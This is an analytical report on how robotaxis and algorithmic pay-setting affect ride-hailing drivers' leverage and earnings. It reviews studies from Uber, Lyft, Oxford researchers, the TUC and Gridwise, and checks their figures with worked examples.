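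Drivers who leave hurt a platform only if nobody replaces them. Hall and colleagues' fare study showed that better pay quickly brings in more hours of driving, and many of the people who supply those hours have few alternatives. In *Driving the Gig Economy*, Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2024) used tax records to follow American workers who had lost their jobs, and found that ride-hailing was a much more attractive fallback for them than driving a taxi. Layoffs elsewhere could therefore send new drivers to the apps just when existing drivers have the fewest other jobs to go to. A second app is also less useful to drivers if it has robotaxis too, because both apps can then cut the pay they offer.

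Flexible hours are one of the main attractions of the work. M. Keith Chen and colleagues used Uber's hourly records to infer the lowest pay drivers would accept at different times of the week. They estimated that drivers gained more than twice as much from Uber's arrangement as they would from a less flexible one.

*Uber versus Taxi* (Angrist, Caldwell and Hall, 2021) compared Uber's terms with those of the traditional taxi trade, where drivers lease a licence called a medallion and keep their fares. In Boston, leasing a medallion and a car cost about $700 a week. In the experiment, random samples of Boston Uber drivers could pay a much smaller lease of $50 to $165 a week instead of Uber's fee. If the lease was $100 and Uber's fee was 25%, any driver who took more than $400 a week in fares would earn more by leasing. Many drivers who would have gained declined anyway, apparently because they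 disliked starting the week in debt. Having Uber's contract instead of a $200 lease was worth nearly a third of average Uber earnings to drivers. Hall worked for Uber.

These studies are good evidence that drivers benefit from the arrangement, but they don't show that drivers have leverage. The benefit, which economists call surplus, is how much more the job is worth to a driver than the next best alternative, so it is also what the driver would lose by leaving. A platform whose competitors don't offer flexible work could cut pay and take some of that surplus before many drivers left. Abraham and colleagues cite a 2014 survey of 601 Uber drivers in which 74% said they drove partly to keep a steady income because their other sources were unstable, and people in that position can't easily give up the income.

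### Whether the threat lowers pay before machines arrive

Several economists have looked in ordinary jobs for a drop in pay like the one from $11 to $9.50. *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (Leduc and Liu, 2023) models a firm that can either automate an unfilled job or keep looking for a worker. Because the firm can automate, it loses less by leaving the job unfilled, so it concedes less in wage talks. The effect is strongest in a boom, when competition for staff would otherwise push wages up. The option to automate can also create jobs, because firms open more vacancies when each one is worth more to them.

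Leduc and Liu then checked the model against two decades of US industry data. When computing equipment became relatively cheaper, real wages fell more in the industries most exposed to automation, while vacancies rose more. The pattern held after they accounted for unionisation and for how easily firms could move work abroad. But firms also buy more equipment when it becomes cheaper, so the data cannot fully separate the effect of the threat of automation from the effect of automation itself.

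*Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019), an unpublished paper, used US survey data and an index of how easily machines could do each job. It found that the possibility of automation lowered wages even where firms had not adopted the technology, and that the effect was larger where unions were stronger. *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (Byambasuren, 2025) found nearly the opposite pattern for unions in German manufacturing. Exposure to industrial robots increased employers' power over workers in routine jobs in parts of East Germany where unions were weak.

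The bargaining formula can explain Arnoud's result. A driver with a share of one half would earn $14 without the robotaxi and $11 with it, a loss of $3, while a driver with a quarter share would lose $1.50. Under the formula, workers with a larger share lose more when a replacement becomes available. Strong unions may also stop employers from carrying out a threat, which would fit the German result. The two studies measure different things in different countries, so neither refutes the other.

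Pay can also rise when workers expect a machine to take over their occupation. *Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2024) studies teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons, in the years before motor trucks took over. Their wages rose before the trucks arrived in large numbers and collapsed afterwards. Young people were reluctant to learn a trade that might soon vanish, so employers had to pay more to attract workers. Occupations that looked vulnerable to computers in the 2010s also had faster wage growth and slower employment growth.

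Ride-hailing drivers probably should not expect the same extra pay. In Cavounidis and colleagues' model, workers get it because they fear getting stuck in a dying occupation, and it disappears if everyone can always change jobs freely. People can start driving within weeks and stop the same day, so they have little reason to demand extra pay for a risk that is years away. A driver who has just taken out a five-year car loan is closer to the teamster's position.

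Displacement elsewhere would hurt drivers by lowering their outside option. In the theoretical model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), workers who lose their jobs to AI compete for the remaining work and push wages down, which gives firms less reason to automate. In the trip example, if the robotaxi costs $8 and the driver's outside option falls from $8 to $6, the driver keeps the trip but is paid $6.50. *Artificial Intelligence and Market Power* (2025) reaches a related result, that firms with more power over wages automate less. Weak bargaining power can therefore delay displacement, but the drivers who keep their trips may be poorly paid.

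The theory is straightforward, and the evidence from other jobs mostly supports it. But none of these studies tests the effect on ride-hailing drivers, so its size for them is unknown.

### Refusing alone and refusing together

When one driver refuses a trip alone, another driver can replace them, just as a robotaxi could. If another driver nearby would take the trip for $8, the refusal costs the platform nothing extra, and the formula gives the first driver $8 as well. Drivers can get the $11 in the original example only when they are scarce or hold out together. A strike means the platform can no longer turn to the other drivers as alternatives.

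Suppose a city has 10,000 trips a day on those $11 terms, so the platform makes $9 a trip. A strike by all the drivers costs it $90,000 a day. If robotaxis can cover 4,000 of the trips at $14 each, the platform still earns $24,000, and the strike costs it $66,000. If they can cover all 10,000, the strike costs it only the $30,000 extra it spends on robotaxis instead of drivers. If they can do so for $11 or less each, the platform loses nothing. However many robotaxis there are, the drivers lose $3 a trip compared with their outside option, or $30,000 a day.

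Robotaxis weaken a strike only if they are free to take the strikers' trips. A fleet that is busy on a normal day has few cars to spare, and one that cannot serve the airport or run in snow cannot replace drivers for those trips. Drivers therefore have more leverage while a fleet is small than after it has grown, which is a reason to negotiate early, as the Pacific dockworkers did. Software that helps a platform find drivers willing to work during a strike similarly weakens the strike.

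If a rival runs the robotaxis, the platform can't use them to serve its passengers during a strike. Those passengers can switch to the rival and may not come back, so the strike costs the platform more. It is also riskier for the drivers, because passengers who switch may never need a human driver again.

American truckers show how much power workers can have when customers lack substitutes. Phenomenal World (2026) describes how the Teamsters union organised about 90% of long-haul trucking by the 1950s. Boycotts of firms that dealt with the union's opponents helped, though Congress outlawed that tactic in 1947. Trucks still carry around $14 trillion of the $18 trillion of goods moved in the United States each year. Ride-hailing drivers have less power because many passengers can take a bus or drive themselves. Drivers who work as contractors also risk an antitrust case if they agree to withhold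 work.

The threat of replacement could also change how many workers are willing to act together. Byambasuren cites a Danish study in which the threat of moving work abroad reduced union membership, and an American study in which people who feared automation were more inclined to join a union.

The machine's cost limits what even a successful campaign can win. With a $14 robotaxi available, a union or a law that raised a driver's share from a quarter to three quarters would lift pay from $9.50 to $12.50, but a demand for $15 would make the robotaxi cheaper. Factories have responded to higher minimum wages by turning to machines. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026) compared American manufacturers on either side of state borders and found that a 10% increase in the minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8% relative to the average.

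## How management by algorithm affects pay and leverage

Even in a city with no robotaxis, software can weaken drivers' bargaining position by making a refused trip hurt the driver more or the platform less. Drivers and unions believe that platforms' software does both. In the largest British study, drivers' hourly pay fell after Uber changed how it prices trips. But a surplus of drivers would also lower pay, and most of the evidence does not distinguish between the two explanations.

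### What drivers see and what platforms know

Dispatch software chooses which driver to offer a trip. The driver sees at most one request at a time, and when none arrives, can't tell whether there are few passengers, many idle drivers nearby or a deliberate decision to pass them over. The platform has a map of every request and every car, plus each driver's record of accepting and declining. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* reports Oxford researchers' discussions of this with 15 British drivers. One described turning down two jobs, worrying about the quiet that followed and resolving to take the next job "whether it suits me or not". If refusals do reduce later offers, a driver who makes $20 an hour and waits ten extra minutes loses over $3 by refusing. Drivers who only suspect a penalty will behave much as they would if they knew it existed.

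When Uber offers drivers a separate price for each job, it doesn't show them what the passenger pays. British drivers used to see this in their weekly statements, but Uber removed it when it changed its pricing in 2023, and it bars drivers from asking passengers. Around the start of 2025 it began showing drivers its average share for the week, but not its share of each trip. Uber has both prices for every trip and can see which offers drivers accept. *The human price of dynamic pay*, Sharp's report for the Trades Union Congress, Britain's federation of unions, includes an interview with Vladimir, a London driver who once calculated his fares in Excel from miles and minutes. Sharp also says that job-by-job offers make collective bargaining harder, because a union can campaign for another ten pence a mile only if there is a rate to raise.

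Mehmet, another of the 11 workers in the TUC report, has six seconds to accept a job. He has to weigh the fare, the distance, the traffic and where the trip will leave him, while Uber can base its offer on thousands of earlier ones. The short countdown pushes drivers to accept nearly every job. It also makes a second app less useful, because a rival's offer rarely arrives within the same six seconds.

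The law professor Veena Dubal's *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023) describes Uber's "quests," which are bonuses for reaching a ride target. A driver might get an extra $50 to $200 for completing 100 rides in a week, but not everyone receives an offer, and the amounts differ. After 90 rides, the last ten are worth an extra $5 to $20 each, so the driver has a strong reason to accept poor fares and stay off competing apps. Drivers also told Dubal that requests slow down as they approach the target, a complaint that came up 28 times in her interviews and notes between 2020 and 2022. They may be right, but people also notice waiting more when a bonus depends on the next ride. Only dispatch records could show whether requests actually slow down.

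Passengers' ratings matter most when a driver wants to refuse a passenger's request, such as an unplanned stop. Lyft drivers' ratings averaged 4.975 out of 5 in the Los Angeles area data behind *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*. Because the scores are so close together, a few annoyed passengers can push a good driver well below the average. Automated scoring also makes mistakes. Dubal describes cameras in Amazon delivery vans that marked drivers down when other cars cut in front of them, and the firms employing those drivers lost bonuses as a result.

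A lockout temporarily stops drivers from logging in. Uber and Lyft locked drivers out at quiet times in New York in 2024 because the city's pay formula made idle drivers expensive. The platform has a forecast of demand, but the driver sees only that the app is closed. Lockouts take away drivers' freedom to choose their hours, but those who get in wait less between trips. Hourly pay can therefore rise while people who depend on the app lose work.

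Deactivation is the harshest penalty. The driver may get little more than a notice, while the platform holds the complaints, location records and identity checks behind the decision. A driver with a car loan has good reason to avoid anything that might lead to deactivation, including refusing a job for a fair reason or complaining publicly. Some governments now restrict deactivation.

### Surge pricing, algorithmic pay and personalised pay

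Discussions of "dynamic pay" often mix up surge pricing, algorithmic pay and personalised pay. Two drivers parked side by side might each be offered the San Francisco trip that paid $14.33 at Uber's published rates. Surge pricing multiplies those rates when an area is busy, so with a multiplier of 1.5 either driver would get about $21.50. Algorithmic pay replaces the published rates with offers set by software, which might be $13 for the trip now and $16 in an hour, but both drivers could still get the same offer. Pay is personalised only if the drivers would get different offers for the same trip at the same moment, such as $13 for one and $11.50 for the other.

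A platform can use algorithmic pay without personalising it. But surges might be personalised to some extent, since one driver and organiser told Dubal that people in the same place see different amounts. Sharp defines dynamic pay as "variable and potentially personalised", so it is easy to mistake evidence that pay varies for evidence that it is personalised.

### Dubal's case against algorithmic wage discrimination

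According to Dubal, a platform would look like an employer under employment law if it told drivers where and when to work, so it steers them with money and the supply of trips instead. She adds that platforms collect detailed records of each driver's behavior, while drivers can only guess at the pay formula. In her account, this lets a company pay people different amounts for similar work, "perhaps for as little as" the system calculates they will accept.

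Dubal objects that setting pay by algorithm makes hourly pay unequal and hard to predict, and can push it below the minimum wage. She argues that this breaks with two principles American law has long supported, a wage floor and equal pay for equal work. The practice also divides workers. A Syrian refugee named Adil, close to losing his car, kept driving because friends had shown him screenshots of better earnings and he thought he might be doing something wrong. Dubal doubts that disclosure would help much, since the formulas keep changing and the company would still have more power. She proposes banning the practice and not letting workers waive the ban.

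The premises about steering and information are well supported. When a drivers' group calculated that Californian drivers made $6.20 an hour after expenses and lost benefits, its members at first refused to believe it. Dubal's evidence comes from more than eight years among Uber and Lyft drivers who were organising around San Francisco, and she joined some of their protests and spoke at hearings. This is a good way to learn how drivers experience their pay, but it can't reveal the formula that sets it, and drivers who attend protests are probably unhappier than most.

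Dubal's definition is also very broad, covering any difference in hourly pay for broadly similar work that results from changing formulas based on location, demand, supply, behaviour or other factors, including decisions about who gets which trip. Pay can differ in this way even when the same formula applies to everyone. A study of over a million Uber drivers, co-written by Uber's economist Jonathan Hall, found that women earned about 7% less an hour although the pay formula and dispatch did not use gender. It attributed the gap to experience, driving speed, and where and when people drove. Dubal replies that Uber chose to reward those things. That is a fair criticism of the formula, but it is different from accusing Uber of paying people according to how little they will accept.

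Suppose a platform has five identical trips worth $20 each and five drivers who would accept no less than $8, $9, $10, $11 and $12. If everyone has to get the same rate, the platform pays $12 a trip, or $60 in total. If it can guess each driver's minimum and pay only that, it pays $50. All five trips still happen, and the driver with the worst alternatives loses the most, $4. If five more people willing to work for $8 log in, the platform can fill all five trips at $8 each without any personal data. Personalised pay might also help some drivers, since the platform could offer a sixth person $13 without raising the others' pay.

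There is little direct evidence that Uber personalises pay this way. WFDD (2023), an American public radio station, reported on two brothers who opened their Uber apps in the same room and saw nearly identical jobs, with slightly better pay for one of them. They could only guess why, and a price experiment or a small difference in timing could produce the same result. A convincing test would need dozens of accounts in the same place, some with a history of accepting low-paying trips and some without.

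In 2021 Uber called suggestions that it varied prices by profiling users "completely unfounded". Dubal notes that outsiders cannot check this denial. In February 2024, however, Uber's chief executive told investors that the focus was "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour. "The right price" suggests that Uber tailors pay as well as trips to individual drivers, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier denial, although the remark may refer only to matching drivers with trips they like, such as airport trips.

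Passengers see different prices for the same route. Consumer Reports had 174 volunteers price more than 40 routes at nearly the same moment. On the 30 routes they checked remotely, the median gap between the highest and lowest price groups was 50%, though promotions explained some of it. Uber and Lyft can therefore treat individuals differently, but nobody has shown that they offer a driver less because that driver has accepted less before.

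### The Oxford study of British drivers

The most detailed evidence on pay comes from *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, by the Oxford computer scientist Reuben Binns and colleagues. British law lets people request the data a company holds about them, and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit run by the former Uber driver James Farrar, makes these requests for drivers. For the study, 258 drivers volunteered their records, which cover over 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

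The records come from Uber's own systems, a big advantage over surveys and screenshots. But Binns and colleagues acknowledge that people who sign up with Worker Info Exchange may be more likely to have had problems with Uber, and the sample of 258 is small compared with the roughly 100,000 drivers in the country. The researchers worked with the organisation for two years and chose what to measure with drivers and organisers. According to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, Worker Info Exchange commissioned the study. The researchers credit an Oxford programme for their funding and declare no competing interests.

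Until 2023, Uber charged passengers by time and distance and kept a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. It then introduced what it calls dynamic pricing, in London in February and across Britain by the summer. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary separately. Binns and colleagues compared the year before the change with the year after.

After adjusting for inflation, gross pay per logged-in hour fell from £22.20 to £19.06, or 14%. Drivers also waited more, and in most months since 2023 they spent longer waiting for a job than carrying passengers. The study had no comparison group, such as drivers for a rival that kept a fixed commission. The researchers accept that changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers could have caused part of the fall.

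Uber's median take rate rose from 25% to 29%, and on some trips Uber took more than 50%. The take rate is the share of the full fare, before any discount, that doesn't go to the driver. It includes any tax Uber owes on its share, but not drivers' insurance, which British drivers buy themselves. The mean stayed at 25% because Uber took less on other trips and lost money on some. The University of Oxford's summary, *Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse off*, reports the rise to 29% but doesn't mention the unchanged mean.

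The shift in which trips Uber takes more from probably matters more than the median. Uber took its largest cuts on the trips with the highest fares per minute, and drivers earned less per minute on those trips than on cheaper ones. Uber kept £11.70 per hour of driving after the change, up 38% from £8.47 in the period before February 2022. Binns and colleagues do not mention adjusting these figures for inflation. Retail prices rose by more than a quarter between the midpoints of the two periods, so inflation could account for much of the increase.

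To study inequality, the researchers used the 114 drivers with records for every month of both years. These drivers' average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07. It fell for 93 drivers and rose for 21, and the two groups' pay diverged after the change. This is weak evidence of growing inequality, because sorting any drivers by whether their pay later rose or fell will produce two groups whose pay diverges. The spread of pay across all 114, before and after the change, would have been a better measure. The 21 drivers whose pay rose accepted slightly more of the jobs they were offered, while hours and experience made no clear difference.

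The claim that pay became unpredictable is also weaker than it seems. Binns and colleagues trained models on one year's trips and tested how well they predicted pay in later years, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than guessing the average. A model trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023, and they conclude that drivers' accumulated knowledge lost its value. But a model trained on 2017 scored 0.79 on 2023, and one trained on 2019 scored 0.83 on 2024, which would be very surprising if the old patterns had stopped working. Uber changed what some of its data fields recorded in February 2022, so the 2022 model's low score may be partly due to that change rather than to a change in pay.

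A model trained and tested on 2024 trips had an R² of 0.89, so details such as distance, duration and time of day explained most of the variation in pay. Personalised offers could still account for some of the rest. If pay per trip typically varies by £9 around the average, the model leaves differences of about £3 unexplained.

Uber told the BBC that it did "not recognise the figures" and that some claims were "totally false". It added that its average share over a week had been stable for several years, which fits the study's unchanged mean. TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) also reports Uber's statement that British drivers took home over £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from a year earlier. That total could rise while hourly pay fell if there were more drivers or they worked more hours. Worker Info Exchange also overreached in estimating that British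 drivers lost $1.6 billion in a year. The estimate, reported by TaxiPoint, assumes that Uber's commission rose from 20% to 30%, as it had globally, but the study that Worker Info Exchange helped to produce found no rise in the British mean.

Khurram, a London driver interviewed by the TUC, received £90 for a 240-mile round trip to Birmingham, or 37.5 pence a mile before fuel. He says his working day has grown from ten hours to twelve. The TUC collected only eleven accounts and wants to end dynamic pay, so its interviews can't show how common such experiences are.

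### What American take rates add

American estimates are higher and show a clearer rise. Uber took 15% to 20% of each fare about a decade ago, according to Len Sherman of Columbia Business School. *Unpacking Uber Lyfts Take Rates July 2025 Update* (2025), by the workers' advocacy group NELP, cites a Columbia study in which the share rose from about 32% when upfront fares began to 42% by the end of 2024. In his latest analysis, reported in *Uber’s Take Rate Surpasses 50%, Affecting Driver Income* (2026), Sherman found rates above 50% in some cities this year.

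That analysis covers about 50,000 trips over nine years, but from only three drivers, in Dallas, Miami and Tampa. Three drivers are an especially poor guide to the rest if Uber tailors pay to individuals. *FairFare* (2025), by Dana Calacci and colleagues, uses a broader sample of about 835,000 rides from 485 drivers and reports lower average take rates, 30% in Colorado and 28% elsewhere. Its records run from 2017 to 2024, so the averages include years when rates were lower and would barely reflect a recent rise.

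The drivers in *FairFare* overestimated how much the platforms took. Drivers' impressions are therefore unreliable evidence of take rates, though the mistake is understandable when platforms hide the figure. Outsiders also have a harder time checking take rates now. NELP notes that Uber published a global take rate for rides every quarter until 2025.

The take rate can rise without driver pay falling. If a fare goes from $20 to $30 and the driver gets $15 both times, the take rate doubles from 25% to 50%. The driver earns the same amount but gets none of the increase, part of which may go to insurers. Trends in cities with robotaxis may also differ from those in the national figures.

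### Lyft's guarantee and what it did for drivers

If hidden prices weaken drivers, revealing them should help. In February 2024, Lyft began showing drivers in its major markets how it divided each fare. It also guaranteed them at least 70% of what their passengers paid each week, after government fees and other mandatory charges. It extended both changes to the whole country three months later.

Rubing Li, Xiao Liu and Arun Sundararajan of New York University study the delay in *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, using data on 47 million rides in Los Angeles, which got the policy early, and two neighbouring markets, which did not. A driver came under the new terms after completing a trip in Los Angeles. The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare 45,205 such drivers with drivers who had not yet completed a trip there, and ran several versions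 of the analysis to deal with differences between the groups.

Across all versions of the estimates, drivers' weekly hours rose by between 8.6% and 33.3%. Their hourly earnings rose by at least 18%, and in one version by 75% or more. Lyft also earned at least 10.5% more per hour of driving. The researchers call the policy a "win-win-win". The smallest estimates for drivers' hours and earnings come from comparing 1,335 drivers who worked only in Los Angeles with themselves a year earlier.

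Lyft supplied the data and hosted a seminar on the work, and the researchers thank its chief executive in their acknowledgements. They state that Lyft paid them nothing. Their funding came from a New York University centre and a research institute.

The gains in hourly pay are too large to accept as reported. A driver whose share goes from 60% to 70% of the same fares earns 17% more, and many drivers were already getting 70%. The most likely explanation is that the data count weeks without driving as zero hourly pay. Average hourly earnings in the data are only $15.40, and fewer than half of the weekly records include a passenger rating. With that method, someone who makes $30 an hour and drives every second week would average $15. If she starts driving three weeks in five, her average rises 20% to $18, even though she still makes $30 an hour.

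The way drivers entered the policy makes this worse, because a driver joined the treated group by completing a trip. Everyone in that group was therefore driving that week, while many in the comparison group may not have been. This could also explain why the measured effects were largest at first and then faded. The researchers repeated the analysis on the previous year's data and found effects of only about 3%, but that check didn't require drivers to be working in the week they supposedly joined, so it would not detect the problem.

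Another result raises the same doubt. Drivers who had received over 70% in every week before the change got no extra money from the guarantee, yet their hours rose by 31%, compared with 42% for other drivers. Li, Liu and Sundararajan infer that transparency mattered a lot. It may have, but it would be surprising if seeing a breakdown of the fare were enough to raise hours that much.

Because Lyft's data leave out waiting time, the researchers cannot tell whether the extra hours of driving left drivers waiting longer between trips. Hall and colleagues found that drivers did wait longer after Uber raised fares. Drivers probably also shifted some of the extra hours from Uber, since early results suggest that those who used several apps responded more strongly. So a gain for Lyft and its drivers doesn't show that drivers across the city were better off.

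### Lost leverage, lower pay or too many drivers

The Oxford figures make it possible to separate the effect of waiting from that of lower pay for the work itself. Dividing pay per logged-in hour by pay per engaged hour gives utilisation.

| British Uber drivers, adjusted for inflation | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay per engaged hour** | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| **Implied utilisation** | 60% | 53% | −12% |
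| **Pay per logged-in hour** | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |

If utilisation had stayed at 60%, drivers would have made about £21.54 per logged-in hour. Extra waiting therefore accounts for roughly four fifths of the £3.14 fall. A surplus of drivers would increase waiting, and the drivers in the Oxford session blamed it on an influx of about 10,000 newcomers. Worse offers could also increase waiting if drivers turned more of them down and waited for something better. The fall in hourly pay, which campaigners cite most often, is therefore weak evidence of whether the algorithm reduced drivers' leverage.

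The 3% fall in pay per engaged hour is small and, like the losses of the 93 drivers, shows only that pay fell. Those drivers' pay could have fallen because Uber could now pay them less for each trip, or because they had to share the trips with more people.

Uber's larger cut on high-fare trips is better evidence of lost leverage. Under a fixed commission, the driver received £7.50 of every extra £10 a passenger paid, however many other drivers were waiting nearby. Uber ended that arrangement without needing drivers' meaningful consent. One driver told the researchers they had agreed to the new terms because they had no other option. A surplus of drivers may explain why Uber could make the change, but the surplus could not have moved the extra money from drivers to Uber while the fixed share was in force.

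A surplus of drivers also weakens their leverage. Sharp calls the surplus deliberate. Even if it isn't, Uber has little reason to prevent it, because it doesn't pay British drivers for waiting, so an extra driver costs it almost nothing. This results from the payment terms and would be equally true if a human dispatcher assigned the trips.

The best test of leverage is what happens to drivers who refuse jobs. Drivers in both the Oxford session and the TUC interviews feared refusing, and in the Oxford data, drivers whose pay held up accepted slightly more jobs. That could mean Uber penalises refusals, or that people who take more jobs spend less time idle. By contrast, once Lyft drivers could see how the company split each fare, they cancelled slightly more of the trips they had accepted and did a larger share of their driving at peak hours and in busy areas.

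## What robotaxis have done to drivers' work and pay

Robotaxis now provide roughly one in eight ride-hailing trips in San Francisco, yet drivers there earn more per quarter than they did two years ago. In Los Angeles, where robotaxis have a similar share, drivers are working and earning less. The strongest causal study, from Wuhan, China, found that robotaxis cut taxi drivers' daily income by about a tenth.

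Displacement includes lost trips and hours as well as lost jobs, but a count of robotaxi rides overstates it. Some passengers would otherwise have taken the bus or stayed at home, and some who take a Waymo to dinner take an Uber back:

*lost trips = robotaxi rides − robotaxi rides that replaced no human driver − extra human-driven rides*

Companies and regulators publish figures for the first term. The other two are hard to measure, and much of the disagreement over how robotaxis have affected drivers is about those two.

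### How far the rollout has gone

Waymo has by far the largest American robotaxi service. It had more than 3,700 cars in 10 cities in June 2026 and gave 500,000 paid rides a week, according to PulseAugur's *Waymo leads AI robotaxi market with 500K weekly rides*. The most reliable numbers come from California, where companies must report to the state regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above the weekly peak in April. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months, and rides fell to around 288,000 a week in July and August.

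Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, and 47.9% of those miles had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the second quarter. Fares from each mile with a passenger therefore have to cover another 0.9 miles without one. Hubbard suggests the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was preparing new areas. If the cars are driving empty for lack of passengers, Waymo could take many more trips from drivers without buying another car.

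Waymo's competitors are much smaller. Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* implies that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, was not yet charging passengers in California. Apptopia, which tracks app use, found that Zoox's monthly users roughly doubled between January and June 2026, after Zoox quadrupled its San Francisco service area. Tesla runs a robotaxi service in Austin, but its San Francisco pilot had employees in the driver's seat.

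The largest Chinese service is Baidu's Apollo Go. It handled 250,000 orders a week in 2025, according to the South China Morning Post, and covered 28 cities by mid-2026. Wuhan was its biggest market until the evening of 31 March 2026, when cars stalled in the middle of the road. The company suspended service across the city the next day. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that about a hundred cars stalled and that China restored robotaxi permits in July after suspending them for months. Apollo Go returned to some Wuhan suburbs in August, but users in one district waited a long time without getting a car, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

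London has robotaxi trials but no public service. TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026) describes the start of Apollo Go's trials there with Uber and with Freenow, Lyft's European app. The cars in Lyft's trial carry safety staff, and EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026) reports that public rides need regulators' approval.

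Waymo still charges more than its human-driven rivals, but the gap has narrowed. The Rideshare Guy reports average Bay Area prices of $19.69 for Waymo, $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft, using data from Obi, a price-comparison company. The difference between Waymo and Uber had shrunk from about $4.80 in April 2025 to $2.20, mostly because Uber's average rose 12%, though Waymo's also fell 3.6%. A passenger who tips an Uber driver 13% pays as much as for a Waymo. Tesla's average was $8.17, which is probably an introductory price.

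Delivery robots are spreading fastest in China. *(Robots) serve the people* (2026) counts about 33,000 short-range delivery vehicles there. One company, Neolix, has around 1,200 driverless vans in Qingdao, a city that had only a handful of autonomous vehicles a year earlier. These vans suit parcels better than hot meals because they can't climb stairs. They therefore probably threaten van drivers more than couriers on scooters. American companies use pavement robots and drones to deliver some meals and groceries. Nobody seems to have measured how either has affected couriers' pay, so ride-hailing is the better test for now.

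### Estimating the robotaxi share in San Francisco

YipitData, a company that estimates spending from emailed receipts, attributed 15% of the value of San Francisco's bookings to robotaxis, according to *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The figure was also 15% in Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix. Because a Waymo ride costs more than average, its share of rides must be a little lower than its share of spending. The conversion takes three steps:

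1. Of every $100 that passengers spend, $15 goes to robotaxis. At $19.69 a ride, that buys 0.76 rides.
2. The other $85 goes to human drivers' rides. If Uber has 70% of these and Lyft 30%, the average price is $16.87, so $85 buys 5.04 rides.
3. Robotaxis therefore provide 0.76 out of 5.80 rides, or 13%.

The assumed split between Uber and Lyft hardly affects the result, since using either company's price alone gives between 12% and 14%. The 15% figure affects it more. The iXBT headline gives a top share of 19%, which would mean about 17% of rides. A year earlier, The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025) reported a YipitData estimate of 27% for San Francisco. Waymo's Californian rides were growing in between, so the gap probably arises because the older estimate covers only the area Waymo then served and the newer one covers the wider region.

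*Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*, by the investment research firm Sacra, estimates that Waymo provides about 250,000 rides a week in San Francisco. If those are 13% of the total, people there take roughly 1.9 million rides a week, which is too many for a city of about 800,000 people but reasonable for the whole Bay Area.

If robotaxis provide 13% of rides, human drivers have lost at most 13% of their trips, unless robotaxis have also reduced demand for human drivers in some other way. The loss is 13% if every robotaxi ride replaced a human driver's trip. If half of the robotaxi rides were new, the loss is about 7% (6.5 of the 93.5 trips drivers would otherwise have had for every 100 rides now taken). Both figures are near the 10% fall in demand in the earlier example, where drivers' hours could adjust enough to leave hourly pay unchanged.

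### Gridwise's three reports

In three reports, Gridwise has compared its users in robotaxi cities with drivers nationwide. Hourly pay was falling in the first report and falling more slowly in the second. In the third, platforms were taking smaller fees.

| | Hourly pay, year to July 2025 | Hourly pay, year to late 2025 | Platform fee rate, two years to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **San Francisco** | −6.9% | −1.7% | −46.3% |
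| **Los Angeles** | −4.7% | −3.7% | −3.3% |
| **Phoenix** | −3.8% | −0.4% | −12.9% |
| **Austin** | −5.3% | No fall | −18.4% |
| **Atlanta** | Not included | No fall | −28.7% |
| **Nationwide** | +1.0% | +1.8% | +6.9% |

The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* summarises the first report, and its title goes further than the numbers do. If robotaxis had taken trips, drivers should have spent more of their time waiting. Utilisation did fall 8.6% in Los Angeles, but it fell 3.1% in San Francisco, almost the same as the 2.9% nationwide, and it rose slightly in Austin and Phoenix. If Gridwise's hourly pay includes waiting time, the two changes together imply how pay per hour with a passenger moved:

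| Year to July 2025 | Hourly pay | Utilisation | Implied pay per hour with a passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Los Angeles** | −4.7% | −8.6% | +4.3% |
| **San Francisco** | −6.9% | −3.1% | −3.9% |
| **Phoenix** | −3.8% | +1.4% | −5.1% |
| **Austin** | −5.3% | +1.3% | −6.5% |
| **Nationwide** | +1.0% | −2.9% | +4.0% |

Los Angeles is the only city where robotaxis appear to have taken work from drivers. Drivers' overall pay fell there entirely because they spent more time waiting, while their pay with a passenger aboard rose about as much as the national average. In Austin and Phoenix, drivers were slightly busier but earned less for the work. Lower incentives may be part of the reason, although incentives fell less in Austin than nationally.

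Robotaxis could also have weakened drivers' bargaining power in Austin before taking many of their trips, because Uber offered Waymo's cars on its own app and so had an alternative when a driver refused. But Waymo had only about 100 cars in the city, too few to be a credible substitute for most drivers on most trips, and hourly pay was no longer falling by the end of the year. Veteran Austin drivers told The Rideshare Guy that their earnings had dropped 30–40% since Waymo arrived. So few cars probably couldn't have cut drivers' earnings that much in general, though a few drivers who relied on busy central streets might have lost that much.

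Trips per hour fell 5.3% in robotaxi cities in late 2025, compared with 2.6% nationwide, according to Gridwise's second report, as covered in The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare*. A driver who used to make 60 trips a week would, working the same hours, make about 57 in a robotaxi city, 58 at the national rate, and 54 in Los Angeles, where the decline was close to 10%. Trips per hour can also fall because trips get longer, so this is an imperfect measure of lost work.

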